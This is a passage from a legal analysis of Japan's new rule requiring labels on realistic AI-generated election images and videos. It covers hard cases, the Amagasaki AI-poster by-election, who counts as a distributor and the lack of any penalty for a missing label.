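Neither exemption depends on whether the picture misleads people about anything other than its origin. A candidate for mayor who wants a flood wall might post a realistic AI picture of the river with the wall in place. Even if everyone knows that the wall doesn't exist yet and the picture follows the engineers' plans exactly, it needs a label if people could take it for a photograph, perhaps of a similar wall elsewhere. If a party uses AI to reconstruct a real meeting that no camera recorded, the reconstruction needs a label too, even if everyone who was there agrees that it is accurate.

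A video edited without AI needs no label, even if the result is false and could be very damaging. For example, someone might take a genuine interview in which a candidate says, "My opponent claims that I would close the hospital, and that is a lie," and cut it by hand so that only "I would close the hospital" remains. Article 142-7, the separate provision on false and distorted statements, deals with clips like this.

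The answer is less certain if AI software does the cutting. A camera filmed every frame, but AI has altered the video by joining words that the candidate never spoke together. The change isn't minor, because it reverses the meaning. A viewer who believes the camera recorded one continuous statement is also mistaken about what was filmed. On balance, the clip should need a label, although a defender could reply that nothing on the screen is artificial.

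The test applies regardless of whether the person in the picture consented or whether the maker meant to deceive anyone. The picture doesn't have to show a candidate, or any person at all.

Basing the label on AI use is practical because a distributor who made the picture knows whether AI was involved, and nobody has to settle a political argument to decide whether a label is due. This helps address the Communist Party's worry about ministers drawing up guidelines on campaign content. But the label is a poor guide to honesty, since it will appear on accurate pictures, such as those of planned flood walls, and will be missing from some of the worst distortions.

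### Portraits and crowds

The ministry's summary directly answers whether cartoons need a label. The answers for the other cases below are interpretations of the wording, and the ministry or a court could disagree.

A candidate who uses AI to smooth their skin in a portrait can rely on the exemption for minor alterations, since voters are used to flattering portraits and few would feel deceived. It is less clear whether the exemption covers more extensive edits. Making a 75-year-old candidate look 50, or hiding visible signs of a serious illness, misleads voters about the candidate's age or health, which some voters care about. Whether such an edit needs a label depends on "ordinary social standards", which reasonable people could apply differently.

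If a candidate uses AI to generate a realistic portrait from a few snapshots, the portrait needs a label even if it is a perfect likeness. The exemption for minor alterations doesn't apply, because AI has created the picture rather than altered it. A faithful AI portrait could therefore need a label even when a heavily retouched photograph of the same person arguably doesn't.

If AI adds two hundred people to a photograph of a rally attended by fifty, the image needs a label. The change is not minor, because voters learn the size of the crowd from the photograph, and people could easily take the altered image for a real one. It would need a label even if another two hundred people had been standing just outside the frame. A photographer can also make fifty people look like a large crowd by standing close and shooting from a low angle, but that needs no label because it involves no AI alteration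 of this kind.

Smaller changes to the same photograph are harder to classify. Removing a litter bin from the foreground is surely minor. Filling three empty front-row seats is also a small edit, but the candidate presumably wants it because empty seats look bad. The law sets no threshold for the number of added supporters.

### Doubles, satire and cartoons

Suppose a candidate creates a realistic AI double that reads the party's real manifesto to the camera. The video needs a label even though the candidate has approved it and every sentence is accurate, because AI made it and viewers could believe it was real footage of the candidate speaking. The exemption for minor alterations doesn't apply, because the video is new. A double that looks like a cartoon character needs no label. A slightly stiff, plastic-looking presenter is a harder case, because many people would recognise it as artificial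 and others would not. Whether it needs a label depends on which viewers the rule takes into account.

This difficulty is greater for photorealistic satire. The article contains no exemption for humour, so a satirist can rely only on the wording about mistaking the picture for something filmed. Nobody would mistake a video of a party leader riding a dinosaur through the parliament building for real footage. The January 2026 clip of two party leaders dancing is harder to classify. Politicians can dance, and the video imitated an official election broadcast, so someone who saw only the first few seconds might have thought it genuine, though most people who watched to the end presumably did not.

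The parties' May agreement gives satirists some support, because it was meant to leave out content that is clearly AI-generated. But the enacted text takes priority, and under it a satirical clip that looks real for a few seconds may well need a label. That would weaken some jokes, which depend on the audience working out for itself that they are fake. Still, a label does less harm than removal and need not explain the joke.

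An animated caricature is exempt. The ministry's summary lists illustrations and animation as examples of material that people are unlikely to mistake for something filmed. The exemption should not extend to computer animation that looks exactly like film, because people could mistake it for real footage. A cartoon that includes a realistic AI scene would need a label for that scene.

Cartoons are exempt even when they are unfair. An AI-made cartoon that shows a candidate taking a bribe needs no label, even if the accusation is invented, because viewers know that they are looking at a drawing, which is all this article requires for the exemption.

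### Voices and text

A cloned voice over real footage is the most important case that the wording leaves open, because the duty applies only to an "image or video" that AI has made or altered. If AI also changes the candidate's lips to match the new words, it has altered the pictures and the clip clearly needs a label. But someone can avoid altering the pictures by using footage in which the speaker's mouth is hidden, or by showing a genuine photograph while the cloned voice plays.

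The text suggests that a video doesn't need a label if only its soundtrack was replaced. It never mentions sound, and it refers to mistakes about what someone photographed or filmed, which suggests it is concerned with pictures. The article's heading says "images etc.", but the body defines this as images and video, so "etc." can't easily be read to include voices. However, people often use "video" to mean both the footage and its soundtrack, and in that sense replacing the soundtrack alters the video. Viewers who hear a candidate apparently confess to a crime may also be more badly misled than viewers who see an enlarged crowd.

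The broader reading fits the rule's purpose better, but it stretches the meaning of "video". If someone imitates a candidate's voice, as allegedly happened in the 2025 upper house campaign, a distributor who used only genuine pictures would have a serious argument that no label was due. Until the ministry or a court decides otherwise, adding a label is safer and takes only a line of text.

A cloned voice in a voice message or an audio podcast needs no AI label under Article 142-5, because the article applies only to images and videos. The comparison of the old and new provisions also shows that the Public Offices Election Act defines the relevant use of the internet as making documents or drawings appear on the recipient's screen. Adding a genuine photograph of the candidate to the podcast's cover doesn't change this. If AI made the photograph, it would need a label, but the label wouldn't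 have to mention the cloned voice.

AI-written text needs no label either, even when it is campaign material, because it is not an image or video. A candidate may have a chatbot write the whole manifesto, and a supporter may have it write a thousand posts praising the candidate, without telling anyone. Automatic subtitles on a campaign video are slightly different because AI has added something to the picture, but accurate subtitles are surely a minor alteration. Subtitles that misstate what a foreign speaker said are not minor, but viewers know that subtitles are added afterwards, so it is doubtful that they could mistake them for something filmed.

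The rule can be harder to apply to pictures of text than to text itself. An AI-made photograph of a handwritten letter on a desk needs a label because people could take it for a real photograph. A voter may be just as likely to believe a fake screenshot of a newspaper's website, but screenshots are made without a camera. If the words "photographed or filmed" require a camera, the fake screenshot is exempt. A court could read the words more loosely and treat a screenshot as a kind of photograph, but the rule's wording better supports the narrow reading, which leaves a fairly easy way to spread a forged document without a label.

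## Which posts count as election content, and who must label them

Article 142-5 requires a label on a realistic AI-generated picture only if someone distributes it online in campaign material or in material against a candidate. The article doesn't list which websites or accounts qualify, so a picture sent to a LINE group may need a label, while a video on a party's official channel may not need one.

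### What makes a post campaign material

Campaigning means seeking votes for a particular candidate, and Ibaraki Prefecture's leaflet *On the Regulation of Election Campaigning* includes indirect help as well as direct appeals. A post can therefore be campaign material without asking for votes. For example, an AI-made video of a packed hall cheering for candidate A can qualify even without a caption if someone posts it during the campaign.

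The aim of the person posting is harder to establish. In 2013 the parties' council on internet campaigning considered when a party poster with a QR code becomes campaign material. It concluded in its guideline that the test is generally what the document itself contains. By that test, the fake street interviews of January 2026 would probably count as campaign material even if their maker only wanted advertising income. But the council was discussing posters, and the definition of campaigning still requires an aim.

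Posts about political issues are probably the rule's largest omission. For example, an account might post realistic AI footage of empty supermarket shelves during a campaign, with a caption blaming the government's farm policy. If the post mentions no candidate, party or vote, it is probably general comment and needs no label, although it could influence more voters than a flattering portrait of a candidate. Adding "vote for candidate B on Sunday" would make the same footage campaign material.

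A party's policy video is harder to classify, because parties publicise their policies all year round. A film about pensions with AI-generated pensioners would need no label in January. If it featured the party's candidates and ran in the last week of an April campaign, it would almost certainly count as campaigning. The rule never covers contests for party office, such as the LDP's 2025 leadership race.

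A post that only denies a rumour may not count as campaigning either. The council considered whether a campaign could pay a firm to answer slander online. In its view, a firm that only posts that a claim is untrue is not campaigning, but a firm that also promotes the candidate's policies is. A realistic AI reconstruction of where a candidate was on the night of an alleged bribe might therefore need no label if the firm's post only denied the allegation, but would need one if the post also praised the candidate. This is awkward because viewers could mistake the reconstruction for real evidence in both cases.

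### Attacks before and after the announcement

The duty to label material against a candidate applies only from the official announcement. Article 142-5 sets no dates for campaign material, presumably because the Act already allows campaigning only during the campaign period.

Suppose a city will elect its mayor on 25 April 2027, with the official announcement on 18 April. On 10 April, someone posts a realistic AI video of the mayor stuffing cash into a bag. If that person only wants the mayor to lose, the video needs no label because the announcement is eight days away. If the person wants a rival to win, the video is campaign material and does need a label, but posting it so early is an offence even with one. Officials would have to work out what the person wanted, because the video could be identical in both cases.

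On 6 November 2026, members of an upper house special committee asked about false information that can spread before a campaign starts, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun. They were considering the dates of the unified local elections at the time. The gap before the campaign matters most in city elections, where campaigns are so short that voters may have formed their opinions before the campaign begins.

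It is also unclear whether an attack needs a label if someone posts it the day before the announcement and leaves it online. The Act seems to distinguish between distributing material and leaving it available. Under Article 142-3, people can leave campaign material online on voting day if they distributed it by the day before. According to the 2013 guideline, someone who leaves a campaign page up after the election has hardly distributed anything new. On this reading, the attack could stay online without a label for the whole campaign.

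The opposite reading has some support in the same guideline. The council thought that leaving campaign material up on voting day might break the ban on campaigning that day, so it wanted an express exception. But that ban concerns campaigning, while the dates in Article 142-5 concern distribution, so the first reading seems stronger. Anyone who uploads the attack again after the announcement would need to label it.

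The Act bans anyone from posting new campaign material on voting day, but this ban doesn't cover a video that only seeks a candidate's defeat. Whoever distributes such a video must still show contact details and, if it is a realistic AI video, a label.

### Who the distributor is

Anyone who distributes AI-generated election images or videos must label them, whether they are a candidate, a party or an anonymous supporter. Minors may not campaign at all, so a 17-year-old's campaign video would be unlawful even with a label.

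The person who makes a video isn't necessarily its distributor. If a designer generates a video and sends it to a party, which posts it, the party is the distributor. The company that supplied the AI tool is not a distributor either, because it did not show the video to voters.

When the council explained the old limits on campaign email, it treated secretaries, relatives and close friends who only carried out a candidate's instructions as the candidate's "hands and feet", so the candidate was still the sender. By the same reasoning, a candidate is responsible for labels on their official account even if an assistant does the posting. A volunteer who makes videos independently and posts them from a personal account is a separate distributor.

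A paid clip maker who posts videos from their own accounts is also a distributor, and the payment may be a more serious problem than a missing label. According to the guideline, a contractor who plans campaign content on their own initiative is campaigning, so paying them is likely to count as bribery under the Act. Labelling the clips or having the candidate check them first does not change this. The bribery rule is less relevant to someone who receives nothing from the campaign and earns money only from views, but they must still label realistic AI clips that are election material.

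The council also considered bots, programs that post automatically, and decided that the person who created a bot distributes whatever it posts. This principle suits today's AI agents fairly well. Someone who sets up an agent to generate and post a campaign clip every hour would have to make sure that each realistic clip carried a label, even if no human had watched it. The distributor is less clear when one person builds the agent and another runs it, but the person who chose to use it in the campaign seems the better choice.

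### Sharing somebody else's clip

A person who downloads an unlabelled clip and uploads it to their own account has clearly distributed it. They must add a label if the clip is realistic and the new post is election material.

It is harder to say whether someone who only reposts a clip is a distributor. In 2013 the council concluded that when a voter forwards a candidate's campaign email, this is generally a new act of distribution. A repost similarly brings the clip to people who might not have seen it otherwise. But a simple repost shows the original post under its author's name, and the person reposting cannot edit it. It seems unreasonable to require people to add a label when they have no way to do so.

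The argument from forwarding is probably stronger, because Article 142-5 has no exception for people who pass on others' material, and someone sharing a clip can usually quote the post and add that AI made it. But the council was interpreting rules on email, where forwarding a message sends a new copy, and a court might see a repost as closer to a recommendation. Liking a post is further from distribution than reposting it, even if the platform then shows the post to more people.

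The article also doesn't limit the duty to people who know that AI made the clip. A supporter who believes a fake street interview and re-uploads it to help a candidate would therefore break the rule in good faith, and more people will do so as fakes become more convincing. The duty carries no fine, which makes this result less harsh.

Each person's purpose in sharing a clip affects whether their post counts as election content. A supporter's clip may be campaign material on the supporter's own account but general comment, which needs no label, when a journalist shares it to discuss AI in politics. Someone who posts the clip to warn that it is fake usually doesn't need to label it either, and the warning would probably count as a label.

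### What counts as a correct label

The notice must appear "correctly" on the recipient's screen. The duty to show contact details is worded the same way, so the council's advice on that duty is the best available guide to what this means.

The council treated a whole website as one document, so the contact details normally belonged on its top page. On a bulletin board, each post was a separate document and needed its own contact details or a link to a page containing them. On Twitter and Facebook, the username that appears automatically was enough, because readers could use it to contact whoever posted.

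This advice only partly suits AI labels. A person's contact details are the same for every post, but some pictures on a page may be AI-generated and others not, so viewers learn little about a particular video from a notice on a website's top page or in a social media profile. A link is also less useful for an AI label, because people who want to complain about a post will look for an address, but people who believe a video is real have no reason to follow a link explaining that it isn't.

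A caption such as "AI made this video" directly below the picture should satisfy the article. A notice is riskier if it comes at the end of a long caption that the app cuts off after two lines, or appears only in the last second of a video, because many viewers will never see it. A spoken notice is not enough, since the article requires something on the screen.

A hashtag can work if its meaning is clear. "#AIgenerated" beside a single picture is probably sufficient, but "#AI" could mean that the post is about AI policy. Even a clear hashtag would be easy to miss among twenty others. The article doesn't prescribe a language, but a notice that most Japanese voters can't read would hardly count as correct.

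A tag supplied by the platform should also count. The distributor has to ensure that the information appears but doesn't have to write it, and the council accepted usernames that Twitter displayed automatically. An uploader who switches on a visible "AI-generated" tag has arguably done the same. But the uploader needs to check that the tag appears wherever viewers see the video, since some may use an older app or watch on another site. Hidden metadata counts only if the platform turns it into a visible notice.

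A caption or platform tag usually disappears when someone downloads a video and posts it elsewhere. Text inside the picture normally stays unless someone crops or covers it, so a campaign that wants its label to survive copying should put it there. The person who posts an unlabelled copy has to restore the notice, and the first distributor is probably not responsible for that copy. The council took a similar view of LINE messages that a recipient's own settings forwarded to email, because the sender had no control over those settings.

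Article 142-5 does not forbid falsely labelling genuine images or videos as AI-made. For example, a candidate's supporters could post real footage of the candidate making an embarrassing remark and label it as AI-made so that voters would dismiss it. The false label could, however, breach the separate responsibility not to distort facts about candidates.

### Paper posters and the Amagasaki by-election

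The duty applies only to distribution over the internet. The Act's definition, which depends on what appears on the recipient's screen, excludes broadcasting. The guideline counts company networks and infrared transfers between devices as well as ordinary websites. A television broadcast containing an AI-generated scene would need no label under Article 142-5 unless it were also posted on, for example, a candidate's YouTube channel. Email also counts. *Ordinary Voters Can Campaign by Email* (Nihon Jiji Shimbun, 2026) explains that from March 2027 ordinary voters may campaign by email without first obtaining the recipient's consent. A voter who emails a realistic AI picture to a list of friends will then need to label it.

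The rule's most visible omission is paper posters. In November 2026, twelve people stood for one vacant seat on the city council of Amagasaki, a city of 460,000 in Hyogo. Kobe Shimbun's *Who Will Steer the City?* (2026) reports that the by-election was officially announced on 8 November, alongside the mayoral election. Four of the candidates' posters showed people who appeared to be AI-generated. One had a tattooed arm, and some were handsome older men beside a short slogan.

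Three days before the vote, Kobe Shimbun reported in *Made by AI? Someone Else's Photo?* (2026) that the city's election commission had told reporters at least one of the faces on the posters was "completely different" from the candidate's. That face was on the poster of Hiroyoshi Hara, whom a commission official had met, according to Kansai TV's *"It's AI, the Photo Is Just an Image"* (2026). Some voters wondered what the posters were for, since a campaign poster is supposed to show what the candidate looks like.

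Hikoharu Konishi, a former member of the Hyogo prefectural assembly who has stood in many local elections around Japan, represented all four candidates and had filed their candidacies himself or through a secretary. The commission asked him to have the candidates visit city hall or send copies of their identity documents, and he replied that the exchange was unpleasant. News On Japan's *AI-Generated Election Posters Spark Controversy in Japan* explains that officials could do little more because a candidate who registers through a representative generally need not appear in person.

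On 14 November, the last day of the campaign, Konishi gave a speech for one of the four candidates, Koichi Sato, who was not there. When Kansai TV asked whether the poster showed Sato, Konishi said that it was AI-generated and only an "image", a word that in Japanese advertising means an illustration of an idea. Konishi said the same of all four posters. Kansai TV could not find or interview any of the candidates.

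Some people suspected the purpose was money. The city pays up to about 610,000 yen per candidate for posters. The head of a firm that has worked on more than a thousand campaigns told Kansai TV that someone who used AI for the design and claimed close to the limit could make a large profit. Konishi answered that the candidates and the poster contractor were separate, and that the posters complied with the Act and had passed the commission's checks. The reports contain no evidence of what anyone claimed. All four candidates lost on 15 November, but each won enough votes to recover a 300,000 yen deposit.

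The commission said it could not order changes to the posters. An official cited freedom of political activity and expression, and the Act does not require a poster to show the candidate's own face. Parliament had tightened the rules on posters in 2025, after posters with obscene pictures of women caused an outcry during the 2024 Tokyo governor's election. According to Shinagawa City's notice, candidates must now avoid content that damages other people's reputations, offends public morals or otherwise undermines the dignity of the poster. A picture of an invented person in a suit does not clearly break these rules.

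Article 142-5 would not have covered the poster even if it had been in force, because a poster on a wooden board doesn't reach voters through a screen. Adding a QR code would not change this. The Act treats the contents of a QR code as if they were written on the poster, but if the code contains only a web address, only the address counts as part of the poster. The page at that address is online, so any realistic AI portrait there would need a label.

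If a candidate in an election announced after 1 March 2027 uses the same design on a paper poster and a social media account, the paper version still needs no label. The online version is campaign material, and the candidate must label it if people could mistake the face for a photograph. Some of the Amagasaki posters might not meet that test. One resident told Kansai TV that a poster was fairly obviously AI, and others thought the pictures looked like illustrations. A better image generator would produce faces that clearly meet the test.

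Voters would learn from the label that AI made the portrait, but not that the candidate looks nothing like it. A voter who saw the label in Amagasaki would still have had a reason to look for a real photograph. The poster firm that Kansai TV interviewed uses AI only for corrections such as removing a reflection from a candidate's glasses, which would probably need no label.

Other people could also put the poster online. If a resident photographed the board and complained about the fake faces, the post would be general comment, but the same photograph would be campaign material if a supporter posted it with an appeal to vote for the candidate. The supporter could fairly argue that a wide shot of twelve posters is a genuine photograph, since a camera did record the board. That argument would be poor for a close-up of a single face, which viewers could easily mistake for a photograph of the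 candidate.

### Which elections the rule covers

According to the ministry's outline of the law, the new rules apply to elections officially announced on or after 1 March 2027, regardless of when a video is made or posted. Elections announced before then keep the old rules until they are over. The Amagasaki by-election was announced too early, so the labelling duty would not have applied even if the candidates had posted their portraits online.

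For a short time, two sets of rules could apply in the same place. If a prefecture and one of its cities both voted on 14 March 2027, the campaign for governor would begin on 25 February under the old rules, and the campaign for mayor on 7 March under the new ones. A supporter who posted a realistic AI video for a candidate in each race on 10 March would have to label only the one for the mayoral candidate. The supporter could also email friends an appeal for the mayoral candidate, but not for the candidate for governor.

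The unified local elections fall entirely under the new rules. The table shows when the main campaigns should begin, counted back from the voting dates.

| Election | Expected announcement | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Governors | 25 March | 11 April |
| Prefectural assemblies | 2 April | 11 April |
| Mayors and councils of most cities | 18 April | 25 April |

The duty to label material that only attacks a candidate starts with the campaign, and the campaigns begin on different days. On 5 April, a realistic AI video attacking a candidate for governor will need a label. A similar video about someone who plans to run for mayor in the same prefecture will not need one for another thirteen days, unless its distributor is trying to get a rival elected.

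## What happens when a label is missing

Leaving an AI label off election material will be unlawful from 1 March 2027, but it won't be a crime, so police can't arrest or fine anyone for it. An unlabelled fake may still break older laws on falsehoods and defamation, depending on what it shows, but few of these laws work quickly enough to matter before a vote.

### No offence in the penal articles

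The 2026 law changed two penal articles of the Public Offices Election Act but added no offence for missing AI labels to either, according to the ministry's comparison of the old and new provisions. Article 243, which carries up to two years' imprisonment or a fine of up to 500,000 yen, no longer covers sending campaign email to people who may not lawfully receive it. Article 244, which carries up to one year's imprisonment or a fine of up to 300,000 yen, no longer covers leaving required details, such as the sender's name, off a campaign email, or leaving the sender's name and address off an email against a candidate.

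The amending act, which lists every change to the wording, changes no other penal article. Its only other mentions of penalties are in two transitional provisions. One keeps the old penalties for conduct under the old rules, so someone who sends an unlawful campaign email in an election announced in February 2027 can still be prosecuted in April. The other lets the cabinet make further transitional rules by order, including rules on penalties.

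The labelling rule does not appear to have picked up an older penalty by taking the number 142-5, which used to belong to the duty to show contact details on material against a candidate. The email offence that cited the old article is among the offences parliament deleted. If any other offence had cited it, the drafters would have needed to correct the number when they moved the contact duty to Article 142-4, and they corrected none.

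A prosecutor might also argue that an unlabelled video is a kind of campaign document that the Act doesn't permit, so distributing it would be an offence. This argument is difficult to make because Article 142-3 permits people to distribute campaign material online and doesn't make a label a condition.

A missing label also can't lead to the further consequences of an election offence. A conviction can suspend a person's right to vote and stand for election, and a winning candidate convicted of most kinds of election offence loses the seat. A candidate who posts an unlabelled AI video the day before the official announcement risks these consequences because campaigning early is an offence. Posting it a day later carries no such risk, provided that the content breaks no other law.

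### How a duty without a penalty works

Japanese law contains many duties that nobody can be fined for breaking. For example, back-seat passengers must wear a seat belt on ordinary roads, but police only give a spoken warning if they don't. Lawyers often call such a rule an admonitory provision. It sets out what people are expected to do and gives officials a basis for asking them to comply.

An election commission can point out a missing label and ask the distributor to add one, but it can't compel an answer. Police have no offence to investigate, so they can't search a home or seize a phone over a missing label alone. A rival candidate can't easily sue either, because Japanese tort law requires a violation of the claimant's own rights or legally protected interests. If the image or video is also defamatory, the missing label might help show that the distributor was at fault.

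The labelling duty may have more effect through the platforms. The amended Information Distribution Platform Act requires large platforms to reduce the harm that several kinds of information do to fair elections, including information that violates laws and regulations. A realistic AI video without the required label seems to fit that description even if it harms nobody's reputation. If labelling were only a recommendation, a platform could hardly justify acting against such a video on this ground.

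Parties and established candidates also have reasons to obey a law that carries no fine, since opponents and reporters would be eager to publicize a breach. That publicity would do much less harm to people who post from anonymous accounts.

### The responsibility in Article 142-7

Article 142-7 covers false content, whatever tool produced it. Since 2013, it has required people who use the internet in connection with an election to try not to abuse free expression, for instance by maliciously slandering candidates. The 2026 law adds a stricter paragraph before this rule that prohibits these users from harming the fairness of the election by publishing falsehoods or distorting facts about candidates, rather than only requiring them to try not to.

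News reports disagree about how strong this provision is. Jiji Press wrote that users would be "urged" not to undermine fairness. ANKASAM's *Japan OKs rules on social media in elections to maintain fairness*, a repost of a Japan Today report, describes the law as "prohibiting" the spread of false information. The law's wording is closer to a prohibition, but there is no penalty for breaking it, so its effect on someone determined to lie may be closer to that of urging.

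In the headings, the labelling rule is a "duty" and the truthfulness rule is a "responsibility". The National Governors' Association called both rules responsibilities in its statement on the law. The difference has little legal effect while neither rule carries a penalty. It could matter later, because a duty to display one particular fact would be much easier to turn into an offence than a general responsibility not to distort the truth.

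Article 142-7 uses almost the same wording as an existing crime, publishing falsehoods to defeat a candidate, but leaves out the parts that make the crime hard to prove. It applies even if the person believed the statement or wanted the candidate to win. But it is narrower in one way, because it mentions only candidates, while the crime also covers people who intend to stand. A lie about a future candidate published a week before the announcement may therefore fall outside Article 142-7 and still be criminal.

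### What prosecutors can still use

Article 235 of the Public Offices Election Act makes it a crime to publish a falsehood about a candidate, or distort a fact about one, in order to prevent that candidate's election. It also punishes falsehoods meant to get someone elected, but only on certain subjects, including the candidate's occupation, career, party membership and endorsements. An AI video of a famous athlete endorsing a candidate could fall under this second offence if the athlete never endorsed the candidate. The fake street interviews of January 2026 fit it poorly, because the women in them didn't exist and the video didn't falsely show a real person's support.

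| Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|
| Posting a realistic AI video without a label | None |
| Posting election material without contact details | None |
| Campaigning before the official announcement | One year or 300,000 yen |
| Publishing a falsehood about a candidate's career or endorsements to get them elected | Two years or 300,000 yen |
| Criminal defamation | Three years or 500,000 yen |
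| Publishing a falsehood to keep a candidate from winning | Four years or one million yen |

Under Article 235, prosecutors have to prove both that the statement was false and that the accused knew it. The Supreme Court explained this in a 1963 decision by comparing the offence with defamation. In a defamation case, the accused can escape punishment by proving that a statement on a matter of public interest was true, and a failure to prove it counts against them. The lower court had reasoned that a defamatory statement that nobody could prove true must also be false under Article 235. The Supreme Court called this an error of law but upheld the conviction because other evidence established the offence.

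The knowledge requirement protects people who repeat what they have read. In an appeal over campaign leaflets, the court held that carelessness isn't enough for a conviction. The accused had insisted throughout the trial that their leaflets were true, and expert evidence suggested that they had believed widely circulated newspaper and magazine articles. The court found it hard to tell whether the leaflets were false, but dismissed the prosecutor's appeal because nothing showed that the accused knew they were false.

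For AI fakes, this reasoning distinguishes the person who makes a video from the people who share it. Someone who asks an AI program for footage of a candidate taking a bribe knows that the footage is invented, while a supporter who believes the clip and uploads it again doesn't. A missing label is at most weak evidence that the maker meant to deceive, since many people will leave labels off because they've never heard of the rule.

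Defamation is easier to prove than the election offence but requires a complaint from the victim. It also requires harm to someone's reputation, so it does not cover a fake that only flatters a candidate. A video that abuses someone without alleging any fact may count as criminal insult instead.

### Removal requests and the missing email address

Article 4 of the Information Distribution Platform Act protects platforms from paying damages to the author of an election post they have taken down, but it doesn't order them to remove posts. The protection covers material distributed during the campaign period, and it applies only if a candidate or party has complained that the post harmed its reputation.

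The platform normally has to give the author two days to object, but it can remove the post at once if the complaint correctly points out that contact details are missing.

The 2026 law doesn't extend this faster route to posts without an AI label. Its only amendment to Article 4 updates the reference to the contact duty, which moved from Article 142-5 to Article 142-4. The update was needed because Article 142-5 now contains the labelling duty. The rest of the sentence in Article 4 concerns only an email address or other contact details.

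Content can be removed faster for lacking an email address, but not for lacking an AI label. This faster route rarely helps on social media, where a username counts as contact details. It is more useful against anonymous bulletin boards and websites.

Platforms have other grounds for removing a post. Their own terms of use may forbid deceptive AI content, and the Act's general rules protect a platform that removes a post it has good reason to believe violates someone's rights. According to Osaka Prefecture's briefing on the 2024 revision, large platforms must also appoint people with enough knowledge and experience to handle removal requests. The ministry's ordinance gives these platforms seven days to answer a request, but they can decide not to remove the post. In July 2024, Osaka asked the national government for operating rules that would get harmful posts removed quickly.

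### A fake posted three days before the vote

Suppose a city elects its mayor on Sunday 25 April 2027. On the evening of Thursday 22 April, an anonymous account on X posts an unlabelled, realistic AI video of one candidate taking an envelope of cash from a builder. Whoever runs the account wants the candidate to lose.

The candidate denies the story online and asks X to remove the video. X could do so that night under its own rules. If X has doubts and asks the account to agree to the removal, it must wait until the end of Saturday to be protected by Article 4, and the campaign will be over by then. If the account objects before then, X can no longer use the two-day route and must judge for itself whether the video violates the candidate's rights. Its seven-day deadline for answering the request is 29 April, four days after the vote.

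On Friday the candidate goes to the police. The video is probably both defamation and a falsehood meant to defeat a candidate, so its maker could face up to four years in prison. But the police must first find out who runs the account, usually by getting records from a foreign company, and they are unlikely to manage this by Sunday. Other people believe the video and upload copies. They too break the labelling duty if they want to influence the election, but on the reasoning of the leaflet ruling they commit no offence under Article 235.

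If the candidate loses narrowly, the result will almost certainly stand. Japanese courts annul elections mainly when officials have broken the rules for running them. A prosecution could still follow months later and might discourage others, but it wouldn't undo the candidate's loss.

The missing label changes little in this example. The candidate can point it out to voters, and X has another reason to act, but the invented bribe is a much stronger ground for complaint.

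If the account instead posts AI footage of a huge crowd cheering for a rival, nobody's reputation suffers, so defamation law and Article 4 don't apply. Article 235 probably doesn't apply either, unless the video falsely claims somebody's endorsement. The labelling duty is the only rule that clearly covers the video, and the maker can ignore it without punishment. The lack of a penalty matters most for flattering fakes like this, since people who make defamatory ones already risk prison.

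### The arguments against a penalty

Article 21 of Japan's constitution guarantees freedom of speech, the press and all other forms of expression, and forbids censorship. Speech about candidates has particularly strong protection. The Hoppo Journal case of 1986 concerned a magazine's attack on a prospective candidate for governor of Hokkaido. The Supreme Court held that courts may block such an article before publication only in exceptional circumstances. This protection is an argument for parliament to try milder measures before it threatens voters with a criminal record. The April 2026 minutes of a Miyagi Prefecture panel on information during elections list similar principles, including private initiative and the minimum necessary intervention.

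Freedom of expression is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't rule out every penalty. A label adds a line of text and leaves the video online. The Supreme Court has repeatedly upheld the Act's ban on door-to-door canvassing, which is surely a heavier burden on campaigners. The Act has also made leaving your name off a campaign email punishable by up to a year in prison. If that offence was acceptable, it would be hard to argue that a small fine for a missing AI label is unconstitutional.

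The rule's vagueness is a more serious objection. People need to know in advance what is criminal, but the labelling duty depends on whether an alteration is minor by ordinary social standards and whether viewers might mistake a picture for a photograph. A candidate who let a phone app brighten a crowd scene shouldn't have to find out in court whether the change was minor. Furuta concludes from the American midterms that it is difficult to determine whether AI was involved, partly for technical and institutional reasons.

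Parliament could reduce this problem by punishing only the clearest cases, much as it did with election posters in 2025. According to Shinagawa City's notice, candidates must not put anything undignified on their posters, but the new fine applies only to commercial advertising, which is much easier to identify. An equivalent rule for AI might punish a person who deliberately posts a wholly generated video as real footage, but not one who posts a retouched photograph.

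A penalty would also give police a reason to examine campaign videos during the campaign. They couldn't pursue every missing label, and their choices about which to pursue could favour one side or appear to. A police visit three days before a vote can damage a candidate even if no charge follows. But selective enforcement is already a danger with the many other campaign offences that police enforce under Japanese election law, and asking whether AI made a video is less political than asking whether its message is true.

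The remaining objection comes from Tetsuya Shiokawa, a Communist lawmaker who worries about discouraging ordinary voters from campaigning. He also warned against leaving elections to "a special few", according to Shimbun Akahata. A fine for missing labels could plausibly discourage someone who shares a clip without knowing where it came from.

A voter who truly believed the clip was real wouldn't be guilty of a crime, because the Penal Code generally requires intent unless a statute provides otherwise. But many voters don't know this, and some would prefer to post nothing. This concern is strongest for private individuals and quite weak for parties and paid campaign staff, who can be expected to learn the rules.

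### The arguments for a penalty

Supporters of a penalty point out that people who want to deceive voters won't label their fakes, because a prominent label would spoil the deception. A duty without a penalty therefore mainly affects people who were already willing to be honest. Their labelled videos may look less trustworthy than unlabelled ones, which would put honest campaigns at a disadvantage.

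A fine might not change the deceivers' behaviour. The maker of the bribe video already risks four years in prison, so a labelling fine is unlikely to worry them. A fine would have more influence on people with weaker motives, such as a contractor who finds labels inconvenient or someone who posts flattering fakes for advertising income. They have little to fear from Article 235, and a modest fine could outweigh what they gain.

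The other main argument is that corrections come too late. A fake can reach voters within hours, the campaign for a city mayor lasts only seven days, and people can't change their votes after they learn that an image was fake. Supporters conclude that the law must deter people in advance. But the lack of time is also a reason not to rely on penalties, because prosecutions take months, and an anonymous poster may reasonably expect not to be caught. Faster removal or a notice from the platform would help a candidate with three days left more than a penalty would.

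A fake video released late in a campaign doesn't always succeed. Furuta, citing TIME, describes one that seemed to show Maine's Democratic Senate candidate threatening campaign staff. It appeared in the week before the November 2026 election, and the candidate still won by more than seven percentage points. In Wisconsin, a Republican House candidate posted fake videos of an opponent and lost. These two results can't show how many votes the videos changed, and Furuta adds that damage to trust in candidates and elections is hard to measure.

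On balance, the case for punishing ordinary voters over a missing label is weak. A narrow fine for candidates, parties and paid contractors who knowingly post realistic AI videos without a label would avoid most of the objections. It wouldn't reach the anonymous accounts that cause much of the concern, but campaigns could no longer ignore the rule without penalty.

### The press criticism and Kawamura's proposal

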